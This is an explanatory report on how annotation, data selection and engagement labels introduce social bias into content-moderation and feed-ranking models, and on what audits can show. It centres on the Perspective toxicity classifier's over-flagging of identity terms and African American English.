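# How training data carries social and political bias into content-ranking and moderation models, and what audits can detect

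## How ranking and moderation models learn, and what an audit measures

Social media platforms use machine-learned models to moderate and rank posts. A moderation model scores each post for rule-breaking or harm, so that the platform can remove it, hide it or send it to a human reviewer. A ranking model scores posts for each user, who sees the highest-scoring ones first. Both kinds of model learn how to score from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The examples are posts that people have marked as acceptable or abusive, and records of what users liked, answered or scrolled past. A model can learn prejudice from these examples and then apply it to every post it scores.

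Researchers look for social and political bias in ranking and moderation models with audits, which are systematic tests of a model's behaviour, code or data. Audits have found a good deal of it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews a decade of work on Perspective, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. One of Perspective's known faults is that it flags too many harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. Tracing such a fault to its source in the training data is much harder than finding it.

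### Building a moderation model

The builders collect posts, and annotators follow written instructions to give each one a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The annotators are usually people, though language models now do some of this work. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. When given a new post, the finished model returns a number, typically between 0 and 1. Perspective's number is a toxicity score, meant to reflect how rude or harmful the text is likely to seem to people.

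Platforms use a model's scores by choosing a threshold, the score above which they act. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes what customers do with the scores. Some delete every post above the threshold. Others send only the posts close to it to a human, or they put posts behind an age barrier, attach warnings, or stop recommending them.

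A model's error rates depend heavily on the score threshold for flagging text. On ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements whose hatefulness is mostly implied, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores still separated the two groups fairly well, since a randomly chosen hateful statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hate and flagged more harmless text without any change to the model.

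Some platforms also use an LLM moderator, a large language model that reads a written policy and judges content by it. According to Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, running one on every post costs too much and takes too long, so platforms tend to save it for borderline content that smaller models handle badly.

### Building a ranking model

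A ranking model needs no annotators because its labels, called engagement labels, come from what users do. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the training examples are posts that LinkedIn has shown to members, and the labels record whether the member liked, commented on, shared or lingered over the post. LinkedIn randomly keeps only about one in ten of the displays that drew no click.

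From these examples the model learns to predict the probability of each action. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram's feed, leaving out some extra multiplications in the deployed version:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is the predicted chance that this user will take action $j$ on it, and $w_j$ is the weight of that action.

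Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even if the model's predictions stay the same. The formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, the model gives one post a probability of 0.10 of drawing a like, 0.02 of a retweet and 0.01 of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A second post has probabilities of 0.20, 0.03 and 0.002, so it scores 0.157 and ranks below the first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the example uses that reply weight and keeps the other two weights the same, the scores become 0.12 and 0.14, and the second post ranks first.

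Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. Instagram partly automates that judgement with an optimisation procedure that tunes the weights in live tests against a few headline metrics. A feed might favour one group's posts because of the predictions or the weights, and someone looking at the feed cannot tell which because they see only the combined result.

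### Where prejudice can enter

Bias can first enter a model through the choice of training posts. Abuse is rare, so builders search for it, and where they search affects what the model learns to classify as abuse. In one well-known hate speech dataset, a single author had written the great majority of the racist tweets, so a model trained on it may learn that author's habits. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues selected sentences containing neutral words for minorities from HateXplain, another research dataset, and found that 85% were labeled as hate. A model can do well on such data by treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

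Annotators and their instructions can also bias the labels. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotation scheme counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Replacing human annotators with language models introduces other biases. Kath and colleagues cite work in which models tuned to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while models tuned on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Those models are now old, but each erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

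Behaviour is a doubtful label for a different reason. People click on things for many reasons besides wanting more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. Habit also affects the label. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer rather than the post.

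Language models absorb prejudice during pretraining, when they are trained on large amounts of general text, before they are trained on any moderation labels. Filtering that text does not necessarily help. Several developers have used Perspective to remove toxic passages, but it over-flags African American English (AAE) and writing about LGBTQ people, and so removes a disproportionate share of both.

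Finally, a model's decisions shape its next training data. LinkedIn trained its ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updated it daily, using posts that the feed had already shown. A post ranked too low to appear gets no likes, so it provides no evidence that the model was wrong. Position also matters among the posts that do appear. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a feed of academic papers on the network Bluesky, found that the rate of likes and reposts depended strongly on how high a post appeared. In an ordinary feed, some of that gap exists because the model puts posts that are more likely to get engagement first, but the engagement labels don't show how much. A similar loop occurs in moderation when a platform retrains on reviewers' decisions and the reviewers mostly see what the model flagged.

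### Error rates, base rates and the meanings of "bias"

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a model wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses. A group's base rate is the share of its posts that really break the rule. How often a model flags a group's posts depends on all three rates, so raw counts of removals are unreliable evidence of bias.

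Suppose two groups, A and B, write 10,000 posts each. In group A, 2% of posts break the rule, and in group B, 4% do. For both groups, the model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Violations caught | 160 | 320 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 490 | 480 |
| All posts flagged | 650 (6.5%) | 800 (8.0%) |
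| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 60% |

The model flags group B nearly a quarter more often even though its error rates are the same for both groups, so unequal flagging alone does not prove biased errors. Equal flagging doesn't prove fairness either. If the model missed 230 of group B's 400 violations and kept its 5% false positive rate, it would flag 650 posts in each group, and a count of removals would show no difference between the groups.

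According to the bottom row of the table, three in four flags against group A are wrong, compared with three in five against group B. By this measure, the model treats group A worse. As long as base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy every fairness criterion of this kind at once.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which posts really break the rule. Suppose group B's true base rate is also 2%, but the annotators labeled 200 of its harmless posts as violations because they misread the dialect or missed a joke. The model learned from similar annotators and flags 160 of those 200. An auditor who relies on the annotators' labels still finds a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, but the true rate for group B is 6.5%, or 640 of its 9,800 harmless posts. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model treats both groups equally, because the labels used to check the model contain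 the same bias as those used to train it.

Test sets can also mislead because researchers often balance them so that half of the examples are abusive, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues did. On such a set, 94% of the flags from the model in the table would be correct, compared with 25% on group A's real posts. Jigsaw likewise normalised Perspective's scores on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of posts with that score on a real platform are toxic. Researchers have nonetheless used 0.7 as a cut-off, often without reporting it.

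"Bias" has several meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that a model flags one group more often, that it makes more mistakes about one group, that its score changes when only an identity word is changed, or that the labels were skewed before training. In a ranked feed, it often means unequal amplification, where amplification is the extra exposure a post gets compared with a chronological feed. Engineers also use the word without referring to social groups. Instagram's "debiasing", for example, corrects for users who like nearly everything and posts that nearly everyone likes.

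### What each kind of audit can show

In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in only one feature and compares their scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. A difference in scores can be attributed to the swapped word unless the word is itself insulting or combines with the rest of the sentence to call up a stereotype. Auditors therefore favour short, plain sentences, but as a result the test doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in real posts.

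Scoring naturally occurring text is closer to what a platform faces, and it yields error rates for each group. It requires accurate labels, as the example above shows, and posts that are equally hard to judge across groups. If one group writes more borderline posts, even an unbiased model will make more errors on that group's posts. The two methods can disagree. On labelled datasets, Google's service had extreme false positive rates for some text about Muslims, but the matched pairs showed no large bias against Muslim identity terms. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues suspect that neighbouring words such as "Islam" were responsible, but leave the question open.

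Ranking models are harder to test because the score depends on who is looking. Feeds that are the same for everyone avoid this problem. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), for example, queried Reddit's r/popular page for 11 months. For personalised feeds, auditors often write scripts that run test accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that such accounts reveal the algorithm's starting point, unaffected by a real person's history. Sock puppets can also approximate a matched-pair test. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates an account's attributes from its behaviour, so that auditors can vary one and hold the other fixed.

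But *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that findings from scripted accounts may not carry over to real users. They may not hold over time either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier audits of this kind reproduced poorly. TikTok may have changed its system in the meantime, or the earlier studies may have had flaws, such as accounts that watched less of the videos they were supposed to like than of the irrelevant ones. Platforms often change their ranking weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes.

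Donated data are realistic because volunteers let researchers record what appears in their own feeds, which reflect their past activity. But researchers cannot use these recordings to separate the algorithm's effects from the person's own choices, because somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

Randomised experiments can separate the two. If chance decides who gets the ranked feed and who gets posts in order of time, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the ranking. Outsiders usually need the platform's help to run such an experiment. Researchers had that help during the 2020 US election, when they switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed. This measures the effect of the whole algorithm, and Li and Gao object that field experiments cannot intervene on a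 single component. That is mostly true for outsiders, but the company does it routinely. At Instagram, adding a term to a scoring formula is a configuration change that ships in hours. Chen and colleagues took six terms in these formulas and compared live versions that used the raw prediction, the adjusted one, both or neither.

Inspecting code can show which actions a system predicts and which filters it runs, but discrimination is rarely written into code. It emerges in training, as *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) points out, so an auditor also needs the training data. X's published code gives outsiders a rare chance to inspect a platform's code, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the 2025 release mostly showed which mechanisms exist, not how strongly they act.

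Auditors have mostly used methods that need nobody's permission. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. In 87 the researchers collected outputs without modelling any particular user, in 48 they simulated one, and in 32 they drew on real users. Three were experiments that a platform ran, and one examined the code of open-source news apps. About three quarters of the audits looked at English. There is less evidence about other languages, and even less about causes.

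### Disparity and attribution

A disparity is a measured difference in how a model treats groups, whatever its cause. Attribution means showing which part of the data, labels or design produced the disparity. Most of the methods above measure disparities, and an audit can firmly establish a disparity without showing what caused it.

Several studies have found that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, over-flags African American English (AAE). The annotators may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been poor, or the training posts may have contained AAE mostly in abusive contexts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell which, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. The cause determines whether the fix is new annotators, new instructions or new posts.

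Tools that explain individual scores give only indirect evidence about training data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used one called SHAP, which hides words in a sentence and estimates how much each contributed to the score. In harmless sentences that the services had flagged, identity words were among the largest contributors. In the matched pairs, words for gay people raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers infer that most training sentences with such words were labelled as hate. This is plausible, and the HateXplain figure of 85% shows that such datasets exist, but the auditors could not confirm it without access to the services' training data.

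Identifying the cause of a disparity requires retraining the model. Researchers have to give the same posts to different annotators, train the same model on the new labels and see whether the disparity shrinks, then repeat the test with different instructions and with a different selection of posts. For a ranking model, they also have to vary the weights separately from the predictions. A platform can do this with its own data. Academics can do it with public datasets and their own models, but their results explain only those models' behaviour, and the platform's model may have gone wrong in a different way.

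## Identity words in Wikipedia comments and the Perspective toxicity classifier

Perspective grew out of a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation ran the study jointly. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. They compared successive versions of each page, so the collection included comments that editors had since deleted.

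In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train a classifier on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of the added comments, 16.9% were attacks. By these figures, more than 97% of the attacks in the combined data came from the blocked users.

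At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and Wulczyn and colleagues dropped the worst 2% or so, whose accuracy on further test questions fell below 70%. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers wrote that they "know little about" the 4,053 annotators. They warned that these workers might define an attack differently from Wikipedia's editors, and that the data might contain other unintended biases.

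### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Jigsaw trained models on Wikipedia Talk page comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, looked for the reason in the 127,820 training comments and found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall.

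Bayes' rule turns these two frequencies into an estimate of how often a comment containing the word is toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}\,P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{0.03}{0.005}\,P(\text{toxic}) = 6\,P(\text{toxic})$$

The word "gay" multiplies the estimated chance that a comment is toxic by six, from 9.6%, the share of toxic comments in the researchers' test set, to about 58%. A model that used only this word would therefore be right more often than not if it labeled the comment toxic. The other words in "I am a gay man" are common ones that provide little evidence against that label.

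"Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "lesbian" two and a half times. "Black" and "white" were only slightly more common in toxic comments, while "heterosexual" and "bisexual" were less common.

The way the builders searched for abuse probably made the problem worse. The toxicity rate of 9.6% is about ten times the rate of attacks in the random Wikipedia sample, so this dataset too evidently has a disproportionate share of comments from blocked users. If only 1% of comments were toxic, and "gay" remained as common as it is now within each of the toxic and harmless groups, about 11% of comments containing the word would be toxic, instead of 58%.

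### Adding harmless examples

Real comments were a poor way to measure the fault. Of the 31,866 comments in the test set, only about 160 would contain "gay" at the frequencies above, and fewer than 70 of those would be harmless. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote template sentences with a blank for an identity word. Whatever the word, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the templates with about 50 identity words produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

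The researchers then calculated the false positive rate for each word and added up the distances from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t} \left|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the false positive rate on all the template sentences and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the rate on sentences containing word $t$. The total is zero if the model has the same false positive rate for every word. A second total compares false negative rates in the same way.

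To correct the bias, the researchers added harmless text containing the worst-affected words until the share of toxic examples for each word matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the models were sensitive to length. Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so they took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 passages in total, less than 4% of the training set.

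More data of any kind might have helped, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles added to the training data. They trained each version ten times. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| | Original data | Random passages added | Harmless identity passages added |
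|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Talk page comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The total gap in false positive rates fell by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The totals evidently cover all ten training runs, since each word's gap can be at most 1 and the gaps for about 50 words could not add up to 74 in a single run. If so, the average word's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and by between 10 and 11 points afterwards.

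The researchers changed one feature of the training data, held the model design fixed, ran a control and saw the disparity shrink, so the imbalance in the examples was one cause of it. Work on moderation models rarely establishes causes. More than two thirds of the gap remained, however, and the experiment doesn't show why. The added passages may have been too few or too unlike comments. The researchers also left the original labels unchanged, so any harmless comments that annotators had wrongly marked as toxic kept that label.

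Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a model gives comments containing the word "gay" toxicity scores that are too high, a website that deletes every comment above a threshold makes it harder to talk about gay people there. A website that holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores would instead publish harmless comments about gay people sooner than other harmless comments.

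### Comparing scores within and across groups

The total gap depends on the threshold researchers set, and each Perspective customer chooses its own. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that need no threshold. Three of them are AUCs that compare different sets of comments, drawn from a subgroup, such as comments that mention gay people, and a background of all other comments.

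- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic comments from the background with harmless ones from the subgroup. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless comments from the background with toxic ones from the subgroup. A low value points to false negatives.

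An invented example with eight comments shows why one measure is not enough:

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| All others | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.75 |

Both toxic comments in the subgroup score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. But the background's toxic comment at 0.60 scores lower than the subgroup's harmless comment at 0.70. That is one wrong pair out of four, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. No single threshold separates all the toxic comments from the harmless ones, because a platform that flags the toxic comment at 0.60 must also flag the harmless one at 0.70.

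Perspective's first public version behaved much like this. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. This means a harmless sentence containing the word received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. In the sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with added harmless examples, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

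Borkan and colleagues also measured score shifts too small to put harmless sentences above toxic ones, and found less consistent progress there. In the sixth version, a harmless sentence containing "queer" outscored a harmless background sentence about 88% of the time, up from 78% in the first version. Such shifts might not affect moderation on a platform with a high threshold, but they would affect which comments moderators read first on a platform that used the scores to set that order.

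The researchers then tested the classifier on 1.8 million real comments from online forums. Crowd workers labelled all of them for toxicity and 450,000 for the identities they mentioned. The bias was larger and more varied than on the templates. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its new examples, but little changed across comments of all lengths. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for those about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, since the disparity shrank mainly where the data had changed.

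Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable labels, and this assumption is its weak point. Crowd workers marked 28% of the comments about homosexuality as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Some of that difference must reflect real abuse, but the workers followed the same rating guidelines Jigsaw had published for Perspective, so the test labels could contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

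### Context that the classifier missed

Template sentences about identity words test one weakness. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) covers more, with 29 tests based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The interviewees complained, for instance, that moderation systems flagged people who quoted abuse to condemn it. The researchers wrote examples of 18 kinds of hateful statement and 11 kinds of harmless statement that resemble hate. They kept 3,728 cases on which annotators almost always agreed.

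A December 2020 test of Perspective used its score for attacks on identity rather than its general toxicity score, and counted anything above 0.5 as hateful. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones.

| Harmless cases | Share that Perspective got right |
|---|---|
| Swearing with no target | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements with an identity word | 84.1% |
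| Positive statements with an identity word | 54.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 28.4% |
| Replies that refer to hate speech to condemn it | 18.4% |
| Replies that quote hate speech to condemn it | 15.6% |
| Hateful phrases turned round by a negation | 3.8% |

By this date Perspective handled neutral identity statements fairly well, although these results can't be compared directly with the earlier experiments because the scores differ. It failed on sentences that reverse the meaning of a hateful phrase, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

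Many of Perspective's errors fell on people who were defending the target groups or using their own reclaimed words. Comparing accuracy by target group would have missed this pattern, because accuracy was close to 80% for each of the seven groups tested, which included women, Muslims and immigrants. Even a perfect result would not have shown that Perspective was unbiased. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test rules out only the weakness that the test covers.

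The tests give indirect evidence about causes. The researchers also tested two copies of BERT, an openly available language model from Google, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. One classified 71% of the cases about disabled people correctly and the other only 37%. Because the two had the same architecture, the training data must account for much of the difference. Nobody outside Jigsaw could make such a comparison for Perspective.

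### Measurable but not explicable

Researchers kept using Perspective heavily while this evidence accumulated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training text for language models. The other 18 criticised the tool.

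The review's first criticism is that Jigsaw's annotators applied a looser test for toxicity than its published definition. The definition is also a problem because it ties toxicity to driving people out of a discussion, yet in one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic content seems to repel some readers and keep others engaged. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

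Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving customers version numbers, and said that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic output. Its original Perspective scores dated from 2020 or earlier. When the researchers rescored the same text in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

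Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was then about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its output had not changed. Part of the drop in scores may well be an improvement, because Jigsaw was trying to correct its model's biases, but it could equally mean that Perspective had begun to miss more abuse. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, and outsiders could not query the old version.

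Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that Perspective's disparities are "measurable but not explicable". The experiment with added Wikipedia passages is a counterexample, but only for the early model, whose training corpus Jigsaw had published, so outsiders could have repeated the experiment. Perspective later covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records, whose sources and annotators Jigsaw did not document. The reason the early model scored "gay" as it did does not explain how a later model scores dialect, or insults in Hindi.

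The review cautions that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Perspective was unusually open, so its long list of known faults does not show that it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, some of its training data and its own tests for bias, and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Its closed competitors did much less of this.

### One classifier as filter, teacher and examiner

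Perspective's errors spread furthest through language models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Each use is reasonable on its own, but using Perspective for both can hide its mistakes, because the evaluation can repeat the errors made in filtering.

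If a filter removes too many harmless passages about gay people from the training data, the model will write about them less often or less well. If the developer also grades the model's output with Perspective, the model isn't penalized for leaving the subject out, and any model that still writes about it gets a worse score.

In a hypothetical example, two language models each write 1,000 passages, including 20 toxic ones. The first model's passages also include 50 harmless ones about gay people, and the second's include none. If Perspective flags only the toxic passages and 40% of the harmless ones about gay people, the first model gets a toxicity rate of 4% and the second 2%. The second looks twice as safe, although both wrote the same number of toxic passages.

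The same problem arises when researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train a new classifier and then test it against Perspective. High agreement means that the new classifier reproduces Perspective's scores, including its errors. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found this pattern in some of the field's most influential resources, including RealToxicityPrompts.

To avoid this circularity, researchers need to judge toxicity with something other than Perspective. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues did so at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one language model on web text and others on versions of that text filtered with Perspective, which they chose because they would also use it to score the models' output. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. By Perspective's scores, it worked very well. Given a harmless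 prompt and 25 attempts, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time, compared with 17% for the strictly filtered model.

People then rated samples of the output. They also found the filtered models less toxic on average, but their ratings differed from Perspective's on the passages it scored as most toxic. After the strongest interventions, most passages with a score above 0.75 were false positives. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". That share is probably so high partly because the filter had made real abuse rare, so false positives made up more of the high scores. Even so, a developer who kept trying to lower the score at that point would largely have been training the model to avoid that word.

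The raters used a lightly adapted version of Perspective's own annotation instructions, so differences in the instructions alone don't explain why Perspective scored these passages so highly. The classifier may have learned misleading patterns from its training examples, or it may have performed poorly on machine-written text, which Welbl and colleagues point out Jigsaw did not design it to score.

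A second automatic classifier is a weaker check than human raters. The DeepMind team used a different tool to filter the models' output, as opposed to their training text, so that they would not use Perspective for both filtering and grading. But they trained that tool on the 1.8 million forum comments that crowd workers had labelled under Perspective's guidelines, and two classifiers with a common source of labels can easily share the same errors.

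### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities, falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026. It offers no migration help and names no successor, referring customers only to "various tools" that Perspective inspired.

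Many of those customers will probably move to LLM moderators. On the support forum of Discourse, whose discussion software had a Perspective plugin, the advice is to use a general language model instead. Some of these models are open, so a company cannot switch them off. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and which explains its decisions. The user supplies the policy for these models, so whoever writes the prompt, rather than Jigsaw, defines harm. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that people track changes to prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier of the older type, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

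For anyone still trying to explain Perspective's disparities, its closure matters more than what replaces it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, but there is no sign so far that it will. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare new tools with Perspective on the same texts. But once the service ends, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to change a word in a sentence and see how Perspective's score changes.

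## Tweets in African American English labelled as offensive

Outsiders could not trace Perspective's over-flagging of African American English (AAE) to its training data, but they could examine collections of labelled tweets that several research groups had published. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used two of these collections to trace the disparity from the labels to the classifiers trained on them. In the paper's opening example, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. In AAE the two sentences mean much the same, and AAE speakers don't take the second as rude.

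### Estimating a tweet's dialect

The Davidson dataset contains 24,783 tweets. Thomas Davidson's team searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech, and at least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset contains 99,996 tweets. Antigoni-Maria Founta's team started with a random sample and added tweets that had Hatebase terms and a negative tone. Five crowd workers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

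Neither dataset records who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets with known locations to US census figures for the surrounding neighbourhoods, and identified words typical of places with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. For a new tweet, the model estimates what share of the language comes from each of these four vocabularies, and researchers treat each share as the probability that the tweet is in the corresponding dialect. Tweets that score high for AAE also tend to show the spelling and grammar that linguists have described in AAE.

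Sap and colleagues compared this probability with the crowd workers' labels:

| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 (77%) | 0.42 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 (6%) | −0.06 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 (17%) | −0.41 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 (27%) | 0.35 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 (5%) | 0.14 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 (14%) | −0.10 |
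| Founta | Normal | 53,851 (54%) | −0.31 |

The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The correlation with hate labels was much weaker, and slightly negative in the Davidson dataset.

### From labels to classifiers

The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. The table shows how often each classifier assigned a label to tweets that the annotators had labelled differently. "White-aligned" means that a tweet's words resemble those from mostly white neighbourhoods.

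| Mistake | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier: wrongly "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson classifier: wrongly "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta classifier: wrongly "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta classifier: wrongly "normal" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too many tweets in AAE and too few in white-aligned English. The Founta classifier missed almost a third of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, labelling them normal.

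Judged by overall accuracy, the Davidson classifier looks better on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it wrongly called 46.3% of the AAE tweets without an "offensive" label offensive. Because it was wrong about only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, those without the label can have made up no more than about 12% of the AAE tweets in the test (0.057 ÷ 0.463). A classifier that labelled every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have been right about at least 88% of them.

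The 46.3% figure is therefore based on a small group of tweets. Annotators had labelled some of them as hate speech, so not all of these errors were harmless tweets that the classifier mistook for offensive ones.

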